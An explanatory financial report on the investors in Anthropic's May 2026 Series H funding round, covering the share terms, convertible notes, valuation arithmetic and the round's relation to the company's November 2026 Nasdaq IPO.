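# The investors in Anthropic's May 2026 Series H round and what they signalled before its IPO

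## The May 2026 round, its investors and the terms needed to read it

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei and several former colleagues from OpenAI, now its main rival, founded it in 2021. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced it had raised $65 billion from private investors in its Series H funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion. Four days later, it sent US regulators confidential draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November.

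In May 2026, outsiders had little to judge Anthropic by besides the list of investors it published. The company had not yet released the detailed accounts that an IPO requires, and its shares had no market price. It named 28 investment firms, three chip makers and one cloud company as investors, and ranked most of them. Understanding the list requires knowing some terms.

### Late private rounds and their leads

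The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares, defines a funding round as a company raising money from investors on the same or similar terms within a specific period. The seed round comes first, followed by Series A, Series B and so on, generally at a rising valuation and share price. Companies sell these shares under exemptions from the rule that they must register securities with the SEC before offering them, so they do not have to publish a prospectus. Investors cannot easily resell the shares, because there are few other buyers and the law may restrict resale.

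Few companies raise a Series H. Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, named Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among those that had. A Series H alone is a poor guide to whether an IPO comes next. The data company Databricks went on to raise Series I, J and K rounds in about two and a half years, and the payments company Stripe raised a Series I in 2023 so that employees could cash out and pay their tax bills. Roytburg wrote that Anthropic "almost surely" would not need a Series I, but based this on reports that the company was preparing an IPO.

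The investors in a funding round are called its syndicate. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms with the company and invests one of the larger sums. The rest of the syndicate then mostly accepts those terms or declines to invest. "Co-lead" ordinarily means an investor who shares the lead's job, but Anthropic uses the word for a second rank of investors. In May it named four firms that "led" the round and six more that "co-led" it. It made the same distinction in February, when it announced its Series G round with two leads and five co-leads. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement how the two ranks divided the work, so the co-leads may not have helped set the price.

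Anthropic did not disclose how much each lead invested. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said each of the four contributed more than $2 billion. Sequoia declined to comment and the other three did not respond. Together, the four would have invested at least $8 billion, about an eighth of the round. That total is only a minimum, but it is a reason not to assume that the leads supplied most of the money.

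### Preferred stock and the $965 billion

Investors in private rounds normally buy convertible preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. The rights that the SEC lists for preferred holders include protection against dilution, rights to dividends and limited voting rights. The best known is the liquidation preference, the sum preferred holders receive before common holders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. Negotiators usually express it as a multiple of the original investment, such as 1X.

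In a hypothetical case, an investor pays $2 billion for preferred stock that amounts to 1% of a company, with a 1X preference. If a buyer later acquires the whole company for $50 billion, 1% of the price would be only $500 million, so the investor uses the preference to take back the full $2 billion. If the buyer pays $400 billion, the investor converts to common stock and collects 1%, or $4 billion.

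An IPO normally ends this arrangement by converting the preferred stock into common stock. The investor loses the preference and holds the same kind of security as everyone else, valued at the market price. A fund that buys preferred stock shortly before an IPO may therefore have the protection for only a few months. The protection is worth most if the IPO is delayed or never happens.

The $965 billion is a post-money valuation, which means that it includes the new money:

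*post-money valuation = price per share in the round × all shares counted after the round*

At the round's share price, Anthropic was worth $900 billion before the investment, which is the $965 billion valuation minus the $65 billion raised. If all the money bought new shares at that price, the investors together acquired 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%.

The figure differs from a stock-market value in two ways. It applies the price of a preferred share, which carries extra rights, to every share, including common shares that lack those rights. It also usually counts shares that do not exist yet, such as those that employees may obtain through stock options. Market capitalisation, the usual measure for a listed company, multiplies the market price by outstanding shares only. The choice of count matters a good deal at Anthropic. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026)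 cites two totals from the company's prospectus: about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the IPO, and about 15.5 billion under agreements not to sell, including shares yet to be issued from options, restricted stock units and convertible notes.

### The investor list

The table sorts every investor Anthropic named, first by the rank the company gave it and then by type. The types are simplified, since several of these firms run more than one kind of fund.

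| Rank in Anthropic's announcement | Type of investor | Names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leads (4) | Crossover and hedge funds | Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer |
| | Venture and growth investors | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital |
| Co-leads (6) | Crossover and hedge funds | Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, XN |
| | Mutual fund manager | Capital Group |
| | Sovereign wealth fund | GIC |
| | Wealth manager with growth funds | ICONIQ |
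| "Significant investors" (18) | Mutual fund managers | Baillie Gifford, Fidelity Management & Research Company, T. Rowe Price Associates, T. Rowe Price Investment Management |
| | Venture and growth investors | DST Global, General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lightspeed Venture Partners, NTTVC |
| | Sovereign wealth funds and state investors | MGX, Temasek |
| | Private equity and infrastructure managers | Blackstone, Brookfield |
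| | AI specialists | AMP PBC, Situational Awareness LP |
| | Venture arm of a hedge fund group | D.E. Shaw Ventures |
| | Trading firm | Jane Street |
| | Other private investment firm | NX1 Capital |
| "Strategic infrastructure partners" (3) | Chip makers | Micron, Samsung, SK hynix |
| Previously committed money ($15 billion) | Cloud companies | Amazon ($5 billion); Anthropic named no others |

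A venture capital firm backs private companies, often from their first years, and a growth investor does the same at a later stage. Mutual fund managers invest the public's savings, mostly in listed shares. Hedge funds are private funds with more freedom in their strategies than mutual funds, and many borrow to enlarge their positions or bet on prices falling. A crossover fund buys both private and listed shares, and can keep a holding after the company goes public. A sovereign wealth fund invests on behalf of a state; GIC, for instance, manages Singapore's foreign reserves. The chip makers and cloud companies are strategic investors, which put money into a customer, supplier or partner.

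Press accounts do not all rank the investors the same way. Quartz listed Insight Partners as a co-lead, but Anthropic's release, including the copy on GIC's website, lists it among the significant investors.

The cloud companies' $15 billion should be considered separately because they had promised it before the round. Amazon had announced its $5 billion in April. Anthropic did not say who provided the other $10 billion, but Bloomberg Law reported that Google contributed several billion dollars under an earlier commitment. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, described that commitment as a plan to invest up to $40 billion. The other listed investors supplied the remaining $50 billion.

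Of the 28 investment firms in the first three ranks, 21 also appear in Anthropic's list for Series G, including all four Series H leads. GIC and Coatue led in February and co-led in May, while Altimeter, Greenoaks and Sequoia moved up from significant investors to lead investors. The seven firms that were not on the February list are Capital Group, the two T. Rowe Price companies, Brookfield, DST Global, NTTVC and Situational Awareness. The first three are mutual fund managers, the type of firm on the list whose ordinary business is closest to the stock market.

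Sixteen firms on the February list, including Founders Fund and the Qatar Investment Authority, are missing from the May list. Anthropic named only the investors it considered significant, so a missing firm may have invested a smaller sum or kept the shares it had. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest.

### The money and its stated uses

Anthropic reported in May that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. Run-rate revenue scales sales from a recent short period up to a full year, so it describes the current pace of sales, not revenue over an actual year. The two figures are far apart for a company growing this fast. Roytburg cited reported revenue of $7 billion for the whole of 2025.

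In February, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion and a valuation of $380 billion. Over the fifteen weeks between the rounds, the valuation rose about two and a half times and the run rate more than three times. Investors therefore paid roughly 27 times run-rate revenue in February and about 20 times in May. That drop is some evidence that the $965 billion valuation reflected more than enthusiasm. But it depends on the run rate being accurate, and in May outsiders had no accounts against which to check the company's figure.

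The company said it would use the money for research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), to add computing capacity, and to expand its products and partnerships. It did not say how much would go to each. Computing takes up the most space in the announcement. Anthropic had recently signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, for another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and for access to processors at two SpaceX data centres. Part of the money Amazon and Google invested could therefore return to them as payment for computing.

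### From the round to the stock market

A US company that wants to go public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The statement includes a prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts, its risks and the terms of its shares. The company may first submit a draft confidentially, so that SEC staff can review it before investors and competitors see it. Submitting a draft doesn't commit the company to going public, and Anthropic wrote on 1 June that its draft "gives us the option to go public", depending on market conditions and other factors. After the public filing, the company may market the shares, but it cannot sell any until the registration takes effect.

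Existing holders generally cannot sell straight away either, because they sign lock-up agreements before the IPO. According to the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings*, these agreements cover employees, their friends and family, and venture capitalists, and most last 180 days. Anthropic staggered its lock-up. MarketWatch reported that some employees and other insiders could sell on the first day of trading, that the first locked-up shares were due for release on 15 December, and that more would follow over the next year. A fund that invested in May therefore had a market price for its shares as soon as trading began, but had to wait to sell them.

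The main dates, all in 2026, were these:

- **12 February:** Anthropic announced Series G, $30 billion at a $380 billion post-money valuation.
- **28 May:** It announced Series H, $65 billion at $965 billion.
- **1 June:** It submitted the confidential draft S-1.
- **26 October:** Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly and applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the number of shares and the price range blank.
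- **18 November:** The SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic priced its Class A common stock, which carries one vote a share, at $83.
- **19 November:** Trading began, as Anthropic confirmed when the offering closed the next day.

Trading began twenty-five weeks after the Series H announcement, and for more than twenty-one of those weeks the public had no S-1 to read.

There was reason to expect an IPO even without the investor list. Roytburg wrote on the day of the announcement that one was reportedly months away, and a day later Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, described the company as quietly preparing for public markets. The list could be useful only if it added information about how soon the IPO would come, at what price, or who would still own the shares afterwards. A signal here means an observable act that should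 change what outsiders believe, because it would be unlikely or against the actor's interests if the belief were false. A fund's investment signals an IPO to the extent that the fund would not have invested without expecting one.

Anthropic's choice of investors complicates the test. Quartz reported that demand far exceeded the planned raise, and that at least one institution ready to invest up to $5 billion could not get a meeting with the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. The investor list therefore reflects whom Anthropic accepted as well as who wanted to invest, and the prospect of an IPO might have influenced either side's decision.

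## What the $65 billion consisted of and what the shares carried

Not all of the $65 billion arrived in May. Anthropic disclosed that the total included earlier commitments from the cloud companies, but it did not mention that about $5.5 billion appears to match shares priced at less than a tenth of what the new investors paid.

### Four sub-series at three prices

Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, splits Series H into four sub-series on its *Anthropic stock* page. The table's last column compares each sub-series with the whole company. Dividing the $965 billion valuation by the top price of $589.01 gives about 1.64 billion total shares.

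| Sub-series | Shares | Price per share | Shares × price | Part of all shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-1 | 70.1 million | $589.01 | $41.29 billion | 4.3% |
| H-2 | 30.9 million | $589.01 | $18.20 billion | 1.9% |
| H-3 | 92.8 million | $20.93 | $1.94 billion | 5.7% |
| H-4 | 70.7 million | $50.48 | $3.57 billion | 4.3% |
| Total | 264.4 million | | $65.00 billion | 16.1% |

The total matches Anthropic's headline figure almost exactly, so the company evidently counted the cheap shares in that figure. It seems to have done the same in the two previous rounds, F and G. Forge's sub-series for those rounds add up to the announced $13 billion and $30 billion, and each round includes some shares at $20.93.

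Investors who paid the full price of $589.01 a share put in $59.5 billion for about 6.2% of the company. The H-3 and H-4 shares represent another 10% and were issued for $5.5 billion. At the full price, they would have been worth about $96 billion.

### The cheap shares and Amazon's notes

Anthropic had no reason to sell new shares at $20.93 when other buyers were paying $589.01. The cheaper shares probably came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance or set by a formula. Earlier prices support this. Forge shows $20.93 in every round since Series E in March 2025. The other low price, $50.48, first appears in a batch dated November 2024 for which Forge names only Amazon as an investor. It is exactly 10% below the main Series E price of $56.09, and noteholders commonly convert at such a discount.

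Amazon probably holds the H-3 and H-4 shares, judging by its accounts. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report to the SEC for the first quarter, Amazon said that it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and had since exchanged some of them for preferred stock. It valued the remaining notes at $42.2 billion on 31 March. At the Series G price of $259.14, then the most recent, that is the value of about 163 million shares, close to the 163.4 million in H-3 and H-4 together. Subtracting Amazon's unrealised gain of $36.3 billion gives a cost of $5.9 billion for the remaining notes, which roughly matches the $5.5 billion for the two sub-series.

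This is still an inference. The S-1's 33 exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, but Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

It is less clear whether Amazon had exchanged the notes by the end of June. Forge bases its valuations on certificates of incorporation, which set how many shares a company may issue, so some of the H-3 and H-4 shares may have been reserved for later conversions. Exchanging all the notes at the Series H price would have given Amazon a gain of about $90 billion. Amazon reported other income of only $53.4 billion, primarily from all its investments in Anthropic, in its second-quarter results, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), so some notes probably remained. Anthropic's prospectus in the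 autumn also counted shares yet to be issued for convertible notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the notes as "already de facto converted", which is fair in economic terms because nobody with the right to buy shares at $20.93 or $50.48 would let it lapse.

The notes affect how much new money the round can have brought in. If the $5.5 billion of notes is separate from the cloud companies' $15 billion, the other investors supplied about $44.5 billion rather than $50 billion. Amazon's $5 billion, at least, seems to be separate from the notes, because Amazon reported it as a purchase of preferred stock made after 31 March. That purchase came about a month before the round was announced. The $44.5 billion to $50 billion is therefore better evidence than the $65 billion of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in late May.

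### Whether H-2 carried votes

Forge lists H-1 and H-2 with the same price and financial terms, so Anthropic must have had some other reason to separate them, most likely voting rights. Amazon describes all its Anthropic preferred stock as non-voting. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier company charter that excluded "Non-Voting Preferred Stock" from general votes. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its S-1 that its Class N common stock, which has no ordinary voting rights, belongs primarily to "strategic business partners".

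At $18.2 billion, H-2 was also about the right size to include the cloud companies' $15 billion, with $3.2 billion left for others such as the chip makers. H-2 was probably non-voting, and the cloud companies probably held much of it. The match in size doesn't prove this, because financial investors sometimes take non-voting shares too, often for regulatory reasons.

### What a Series H share paid

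Forge lists the same terms for all four sub-series: a 1x non-participating liquidation preference, a 6% non-cumulative dividend and one-to-one conversion.

The 1x preference is $589.01 for an H-1 share and $20.93 for an H-3 share. "Non-participating" means the holder must either take this sum or convert to common stock. A participating holder would take the preference first and then a portion of what remained.

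The six per cent dividend comes to $35.34 a year on a $589.01 share, but because it is non-cumulative, it is due only if the board declares it, and a missed year does not carry over. Its main use is to stop a company from paying dividends to common holders while preferred holders get none. One-to-one conversion means each preferred share becomes one common share, with an adjustment if the company later splits its stock.

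Suppose a fund paid $1 billion for about 1.7 million H-1 shares. For simplicity, assume that Anthropic has no debts to repay first and that all 1.64 billion shares exist.

If a buyer acquired Anthropic for $300 billion, an equal division would give every share $183. Series H investors would instead take back the $589.01 they paid per share, and most Series G investors would take back their $259.14. Those two groups would collect about $89 billion, leaving $211 billion for the other 1.42 billion shares, or about $148 each. The fund would get its $1 billion back. If it had converted its shares, it would have received about $250 million.

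At a sale price of $965 billion, the preference and conversion are both worth $589.01 a share, so the fund gets $1 billion either way. Above that price, it converts. If all H-1 and H-2 stock had been participating, the fund would have collected about $1.9 billion from the same sale, at the expense of the other holders.

An IPO removes the choice and leaves the fund with common stock at the market price.

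| Outcome | What the fund has | Value of its $1 billion investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale at $300 billion | Its preference | $1 billion |
| Sale at $965 billion | Its preference or common stock | $1 billion |
| IPO at $83 a share | Common stock | About $1.4 billion, assuming a ten-for-one split |
| Market value falls to $300 billion after the IPO | Common stock | About $310 million |

The company's value is $300 billion in both the first and last rows, but the fund gets more than three times as much in the sale.

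This protection was considerable until the IPO. Forge lists every series at the same rank, so no investor is paid ahead of another, and all would share a shortfall in proportion. The preferences of all series total about $118 billion. Ignoring debts, Series H investors would have lost money in a sale only if the price was below that total, which is 88% less than the May valuation.

These terms are ordinary, and milder than some late-stage investors get. Anthropic had more offers than it could accept, so the terms alone don't show whether the Series H investors felt little need for protection or had no leverage to demand it.

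### The price in today's shares

Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share was 86% below $589.01, but the number of shares had also grown. The prospectus lists 13.4 billion shares outstanding and 15.5 billion under lock-up, roughly eight and nine and a half times the 1.64 billion implied in May. New issues cannot explain so large an increase, so Anthropic must have split its stock, giving holders several new shares for each old one.

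The ratio was most likely ten for one. That would make the May count 16.4 billion shares, which is plausible beside the lock-up figure of 15.5 billion because the latter excludes shares sold to the public. A Series H share would then have cost the equivalent of $58.90. The counts don't establish the exact ratio, and at nine for one the price would be about $65.

A split leaves each holder's stake unchanged, but differences in how shares are counted can still distort a comparison between the round and the IPO. At $83 each, the 13.4 billion outstanding shares were worth $1.11 trillion, only 15% more than the $965 billion valuation in May, even though the price per share had risen 41%, assuming a ten-for-one split. Most of the gap between those percentages arises because the May valuation included shares that did not yet exist. Using the prospectus's narrower share count, Anthropic would have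 been worth about $790 billion at the Series H price.

### How far the $965 billion overstated the company's value

A post-money valuation prices every share like the newest preferred one. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, a 2020 paper by the finance scholars Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, measured how misleading this is for 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and used an option-pricing model to estimate what each class was worth, given the range of prices at which investors might eventually exit.

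Reported valuations were on average 48% above estimated fair value, and more than 100% above it for 14 companies. The headline price overvalued common shares by 56% on average.

Much of the excess came from special protections for the newest investors. Thirty per cent of the companies had given them seniority over all other investors. Fifteen per cent had guaranteed them a minimum return in an IPO, usually by issuing extra shares if the offering price was too low, and 24% had let them veto an IPO below a certain price. Anthropic's Series H had no seniority, and its listed conversion ratio was one to one. Forge's list does not cover vetoes or guarantees, so the Series H shares may have carried either.

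With equal rank and a 1x preference, a Series H share was worth more than a common share mainly in a sale or liquidation at a much lower price, and an IPO would end that advantage. Subtracting 48% from Anthropic's valuation would therefore be a mistake. Even a valuation that was 48% too high would need a cut of only about a third.

As a rough calculation, suppose that in May there was a 10% chance of a $300 billion sale, and that otherwise all shares would end up worth the same. In the sale, an H-1 share would receive about $441 more than a common share. A 10% chance of that is worth $44, so a common share would be worth about $545 and the headline price would overstate its value by about 8%. The 10% is only an assumption, but the chance of such a sale would have to be several times higher to produce an overstatement close to the study's average.

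Gornall and Strebulaev's finding applies more strongly to a company with no IPO in sight. Their method assumes the newest shares are fairly priced and estimates what the others are worth, so an outsider could not have used it to judge whether $589.01 was a sensible price.

### Why a higher share price produced a loss

Anthropic's accounts, published in October, showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, attributed about $72.4 billion of the loss, or 90%, to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, gave the same figure and described the charges as non-cash. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), a Reuters report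 based on a draft prospectus, also linked the charge to debt that could convert into shares.

The loss follows from how companies account for such notes. A note that converts at $20.93 gives its holder a claim on shares at that price. When the price investors paid for Anthropic's shares rose from $259.14 to $589.01, each share it owed became worth about $330 more. If the company carries the note at fair value, it has to record that increase as a loss, even though it has paid no cash. Ordinary preferred stock generally does not have this effect, because it is not a debt that the company must keep revaluing.

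Multiplying $330 by the 163.4 million shares in H-3 and H-4 gives about $54 billion, or three quarters of the $72.4 billion charge. This estimate assumes that both sub-series correspond to notes and that Anthropic valued them close to the latest round's price. The timing supports the estimate. Amazon valued its notes at $45.8 billion at the end of December and, after converting some, at $42.2 billion at the end of March, so most of the increase must have come with Series H.

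Franzen reported a further $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. The operating loss, which excludes these revaluations, was $693 million, compared with $2.14 billion a year earlier. Operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, partly because of when customers paid and when bills fell due. Anthropic still had most of the money investors had supplied. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO* cites $141.1 billion of capital raised by 30 June and $131.7 billion held in cash and short-term investments.

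The $80.7 billion is a poor measure of what it cost to run Anthropic, and it would have been much smaller if the Series H investors had paid a lower price. Conversely, while Anthropic carries such notes at fair value, a fall in its share price will reduce the liability it records and add to its reported profit.

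## Crossover, hedge and venture funds that led the round

Eight of the ten firms that led or co-led Series H were crossover, hedge or venture investors. The other two were Capital Group and GIC. Some funds let their backers withdraw money every quarter, while others let them do so only after a decade. This affects how much a fund needs an IPO and what it can do with the shares afterwards.

### How venture and crossover funds work

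A classic venture fund raises a fixed sum from pension funds, university endowments, foundations and wealthy families, and invests most of it in the first few years. When one of its companies goes public or is sold, the fund gives its backers cash or shares. Backers generally cannot withdraw their money before then, and HedgeTrace's *Venture Capital vs Hedge Funds* puts the usual lock-up at 10 to 12 years. The manager commonly charges about 2% a year plus 20% of the profits, and collects most of that profit share only as the fund returns money to its backers.

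A hedge fund has no end date, but its investors can usually withdraw every quarter or every year, so the manager must own assets it can sell quickly. The fees are similar, except that a hedge fund usually takes its share of the profits annually, including gains on investments it hasn't sold.

Crossover firms invest in both private and listed shares. Some hold both in one fund, often with a limit on the private portion. Others run a separate private fund in which investors' money is locked up. Tiger Global, a New York firm that was among the busiest startup investors of 2021, did both. In a mixed fund, the manager often can't take a share of the profit on a private holding until it is sold or listed, because the manager would otherwise earn fees based on its own estimate of the holding's value.

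After the 2008 financial crisis, hedge funds concentrated on assets they could easily sell. Competition then pushed them back towards private investments, which had generally performed better, according to *Hedge Funds Increasing Investing in Private Opportunities*, a white paper by the law firm Olshan.

A crossover fund can keep its shares after an IPO as part of its listed holdings. Its analysts can follow the company as they already follow its listed suppliers and rivals. The IPO still helps the fund, because it replaces an estimated value with a market price and lets the manager sell the shares if investors want their money back.

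Venture firms are under more pressure to return money to their investors. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early Anthropic investor that is missing from the May list, described the job as "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). But a ten-year fund that bought its first Anthropic shares in 2025 or 2026 could probably hold them into the 2030s. Some venture firms have also restructured, as Sequoia did in 2021 when it set up an open-ended fund to keep shares in successful companies long after their IPOs. Venture firms' presence in a late round is therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone will sell.

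### Earlier investments in Anthropic

The table combines investor lists from Anthropic and Forge with press reports. It omits purchases from other shareholders, which rarely become public. The prices are from before Anthropic's stock split, and Series H shares cost $589.01 each.

| Firm | Rounds joined | Main share price in the first of them | Reported investment before the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
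| Altimeter | F, G, H | $140.97 | More than $2 billion in H |
| Dragoneer | G, H | $259.14 | More than $2 billion in H |
| Greenoaks | G, H | $259.14 | More than $2 billion in H |
| Sequoia | G, H | $259.14 | About $3 billion in total |
| Coatue | F, G, H | $140.97 | No figure |
| D1 | E, F, G, H | $56.09 | No figure |
| XN | F, G, H | $140.97 | No figure |
| ICONIQ | F, G, H | $140.97 | More than $6 billion in total |
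| Lightspeed | D, E, F, G, H | $30.00 | More than $3.5 billion in total |
| General Catalyst | E, F, G, H | $56.09 | No figure |
| Insight Partners | F, G, H | $140.97 | No figure |
| DST Global | H | $589.01 | No figure |
| D.E. Shaw Ventures | G, H | $259.14 | No figure |
| Jane Street | E, F, G, H | $56.09 | No figure |

Forge also lists Coatue and General Catalyst as investors in the May 2023 Series C. This is doubtful, at least for Coatue, whose founder said in a statement quoted by Institutional Investor that the firm first invested in Anthropic in 2025.

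Only DST Global was new. All eight of the crossover, hedge and venture firms that led or co-led Series H already owned Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to interpret why they paid $589.01 a share. They had probably seen more of the company's results than a newcomer had, so their decision to buy more is informative. But a high price also raised the value of the shares they already held. An investor that put $1 billion into Series G held shares worth about $2.3 billion at the Series H price, and could report the gain to its own backers. This incentive probably had a limited effect on the four leads, each of which reportedly paid more than $2 billion for new shares at the higher price.

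### The crossover and hedge funds

Altimeter, which Brad Gerstner founded in 2008, invests mainly in technology companies, both listed and private. Dragoneer, a San Francisco firm led by managing partner Marc Stad, does the same. Both can hold a company through its IPO and buy more afterwards.

None of the statements from the four leads in Anthropic's announcement mentioned an IPO. Stad said the technology was still "in the earliest days" of its development and commercialisation. That would fit a plan to hold the shares for years, but a lead investor has good reason to sound patient in a press release.

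Coatue and D1 Capital Partners are hedge fund managers with large holdings in private companies. Philippe Laffont founded Coatue in 1999 after working for Julian Robertson at the hedge fund firm Tiger Management. Daniel Sundheim founded D1 in 2018. Institutional Investor described the two as among Anthropic's biggest hedge fund investors, although the S-1 showed that no hedge fund or venture firm held 5% or more. D1 bought shares in March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, and Coatue followed that September.

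XN, a smaller New York firm founded by Gaurav Kapadia, also invests in both public and private markets. It joined Series F and G before co-leading Series H in May.

### The venture and growth firms

Greenoaks, which Neil Mehta runs, makes large investments in a few companies. Sequoia, one of Silicon Valley's oldest venture firms, backed OpenAI early but was late to invest in Anthropic. According to 金融界's *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site JRJ that relies on people familiar with the matter, Sequoia first invested in early 2026 and had put in $3 billion for about 1% of the company.

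The $3 billion investment and the 1% stake don't match. If Sequoia had spent all $3 billion at the Series G price, it would own only about 0.7% of the 1.64 billion shares implied in May. If at least $2 billion went into Series H, as Bloomberg Law's sources indicated, its stake would be about 0.4%. Perhaps Sequoia invested more than $3 billion or bought cheaper shares from other holders, or the 1% may be a loose estimate. The dollar amount is safer to use because a second report repeats it and it fits the reported size of Sequoia's Series H investment.

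ICONIQ manages the wealth of technology founders and executives and also runs growth funds. 金融界 reported that it first invested at the $183 billion valuation of Series F and had since put in more than $6 billion, its largest investment in any company. At the Series H price, its stake was worth about $17 billion, so ICONIQ must have bought most of its shares before May. If its total was close to $6 billion and it paid the prices in the funding rounds, it spent at most about $2.5 billion in Series H, because spending more of that total at $589.01 a share would have left it with too few shares to reach $17 billion.

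Lightspeed has backed Anthropic for longer than any other venture firm in the table. It led Series E in March 2025 and owns less than 2% of the company, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It had invested more than $3.5 billion across all its rounds, and at the IPO price its stake was worth about $25 billion, roughly seven times as much. Most of that gain must have come from shares it bought before Series H, since a Series H share had risen only about 41%, assuming a ten-for-one split.

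The totals for Sequoia, ICONIQ and Lightspeed all date from before the IPO, so they leave out any shares the three firms bought in it. 金融界 published its report on 23 October. On 18 November, the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published *Anthropic获老股东加码，红杉资本、光速创投等拟向其IPO再投数十亿美元*, a short item that gave the same amounts for Sequoia and ICONIQ, added Lightspeed's, and reported that all three planned to buy more shares in the offering.

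General Catalyst and Insight Partners had been investing in Anthropic since 2025. General Catalyst began as an early-stage venture firm and now invests at every stage, while Insight specialises in software companies that are already growing quickly. DST Global, Yuri Milner's investment firm, is known for buying large stakes in internet companies, including Facebook, shortly before they go public. It first appeared on an Anthropic investor list four days before the draft S-1. One purchase by a firm that specialises in investing late adds little to the press reports of an IPO, though DST's history makes the timing suggestive.

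### D.E. Shaw Ventures and Jane Street

D.E. Shaw Ventures belongs to the D.E. Shaw group, a hedge fund manager known for computer-driven trading. It joined both of Anthropic's 2026 rounds.

Jane Street is a firm that trades with its own money. It has no outside fund investors who could demand cash in a falling market, so it can hold private shares as long as its partners like. It had been an investor since Series E, more than a year before Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. Its participation in Series H is therefore weaker evidence of an expected IPO than an investment by a fund that faces frequent withdrawals would be.

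### Why a fund would buy months before an IPO

The simplest reason to invest before the IPO is to be sure of getting enough shares. In a private round, a fund knows how much it is getting before it pays. In an IPO, the company and its banks decide who gets shares at the offer price, and a fund that asks for $2 billion worth may receive a small fraction and have to buy the rest on the open market. Dina reported that hedge funds that missed the Anthropic offering paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, 34% more than the offer price.

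Research on mutual funds, which face the same rationing, supports this motive. *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms* found that the prospect of IPO allocations, along with higher risk-adjusted returns, helped explain why these funds had invested more in private firms.

The private price may also be lower, but a buyer in May could not have counted on a discount as large as the 41% gap between the Series H and IPO prices. Part of that gap probably reflects Anthropic's growth over the summer, and part compensated buyers for the risk that the IPO would not happen and for holding shares that were hard to sell.

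Private investors may get better information, too. A company raising billions usually shows serious investors its accounts under a confidentiality agreement, and large shareholders often receive regular reports afterwards. The public did not see Anthropic's accounts until October. But confidential information can also restrict a firm that trades listed shares. For example, if the firm learns how much Anthropic plans to spend with a listed chip supplier, it may have to stop trading that supplier's stock.

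Finally, an existing investor has a better chance of getting shares when the company next sells them. Preferred shareholders often have a contractual right to buy enough shares in later private rounds to maintain their ownership percentage. That right usually does not extend to an IPO, where a fund's allocation depends more on its relationship with the company and its banks.

Investors who bought in May could not know when they would be able to sell. In August, Anthropic was still deciding whether to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and whether to impose longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

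### How crossover investors got stuck in 2022

Tiger Global shows what can go wrong when the stock market falls before a fund's private companies go public. The firm began as a hedge fund in 2001 and expanded rapidly into startups. Financial Advisor's *Tiger Global’s Day of Reckoning May Never Come* put its assets at about $95 billion in October 2021, around two thirds of it in venture capital. The firm backed 315 startups that year, according to PitchBook data that deBoer-Jones cited.

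Technology stocks fell sharply in 2022, and few companies could go public. Tiger Global's hedge fund lost about $17 billion in four months, erasing around two thirds of its gains since 2001, according to LCH Investments estimates reported in *Hedge fund loses $17 billion in tech selloff* (Taylor, 2022). Over the full year, the hedge fund lost 56% and a fund that only bet on rising shares lost 67%, according to Private Equity Wire. The firm also cut the value of its venture investments by about 33%, or $23 billion.

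The private valuations fell more slowly. Woo reported in *Tiger Global Management's $12.7 Billion Venture Fund Records 20% Loss* that the fund, launched in October 2021, showed a loss of 8% in June 2022, 11% in September and 20% in December. Unlisted shares have no daily price, so their stated value depends on the manager's estimates and occasional new funding rounds.

This delay creates a problem for a fund that holds both kinds of shares. Suppose it has $7 billion in listed shares and $3 billion in private ones. The listed shares lose half their value, while the manager marks the private ones down by only 10%. The fund now has $3.5 billion in listed shares and $2.7 billion in private ones, so private shares have grown from 30% of the fund to 44%. If investors then withdraw $1.5 billion, the manager has to sell listed shares to pay them, which leaves the remaining investors with 57% of their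 fund in private shares it cannot sell.

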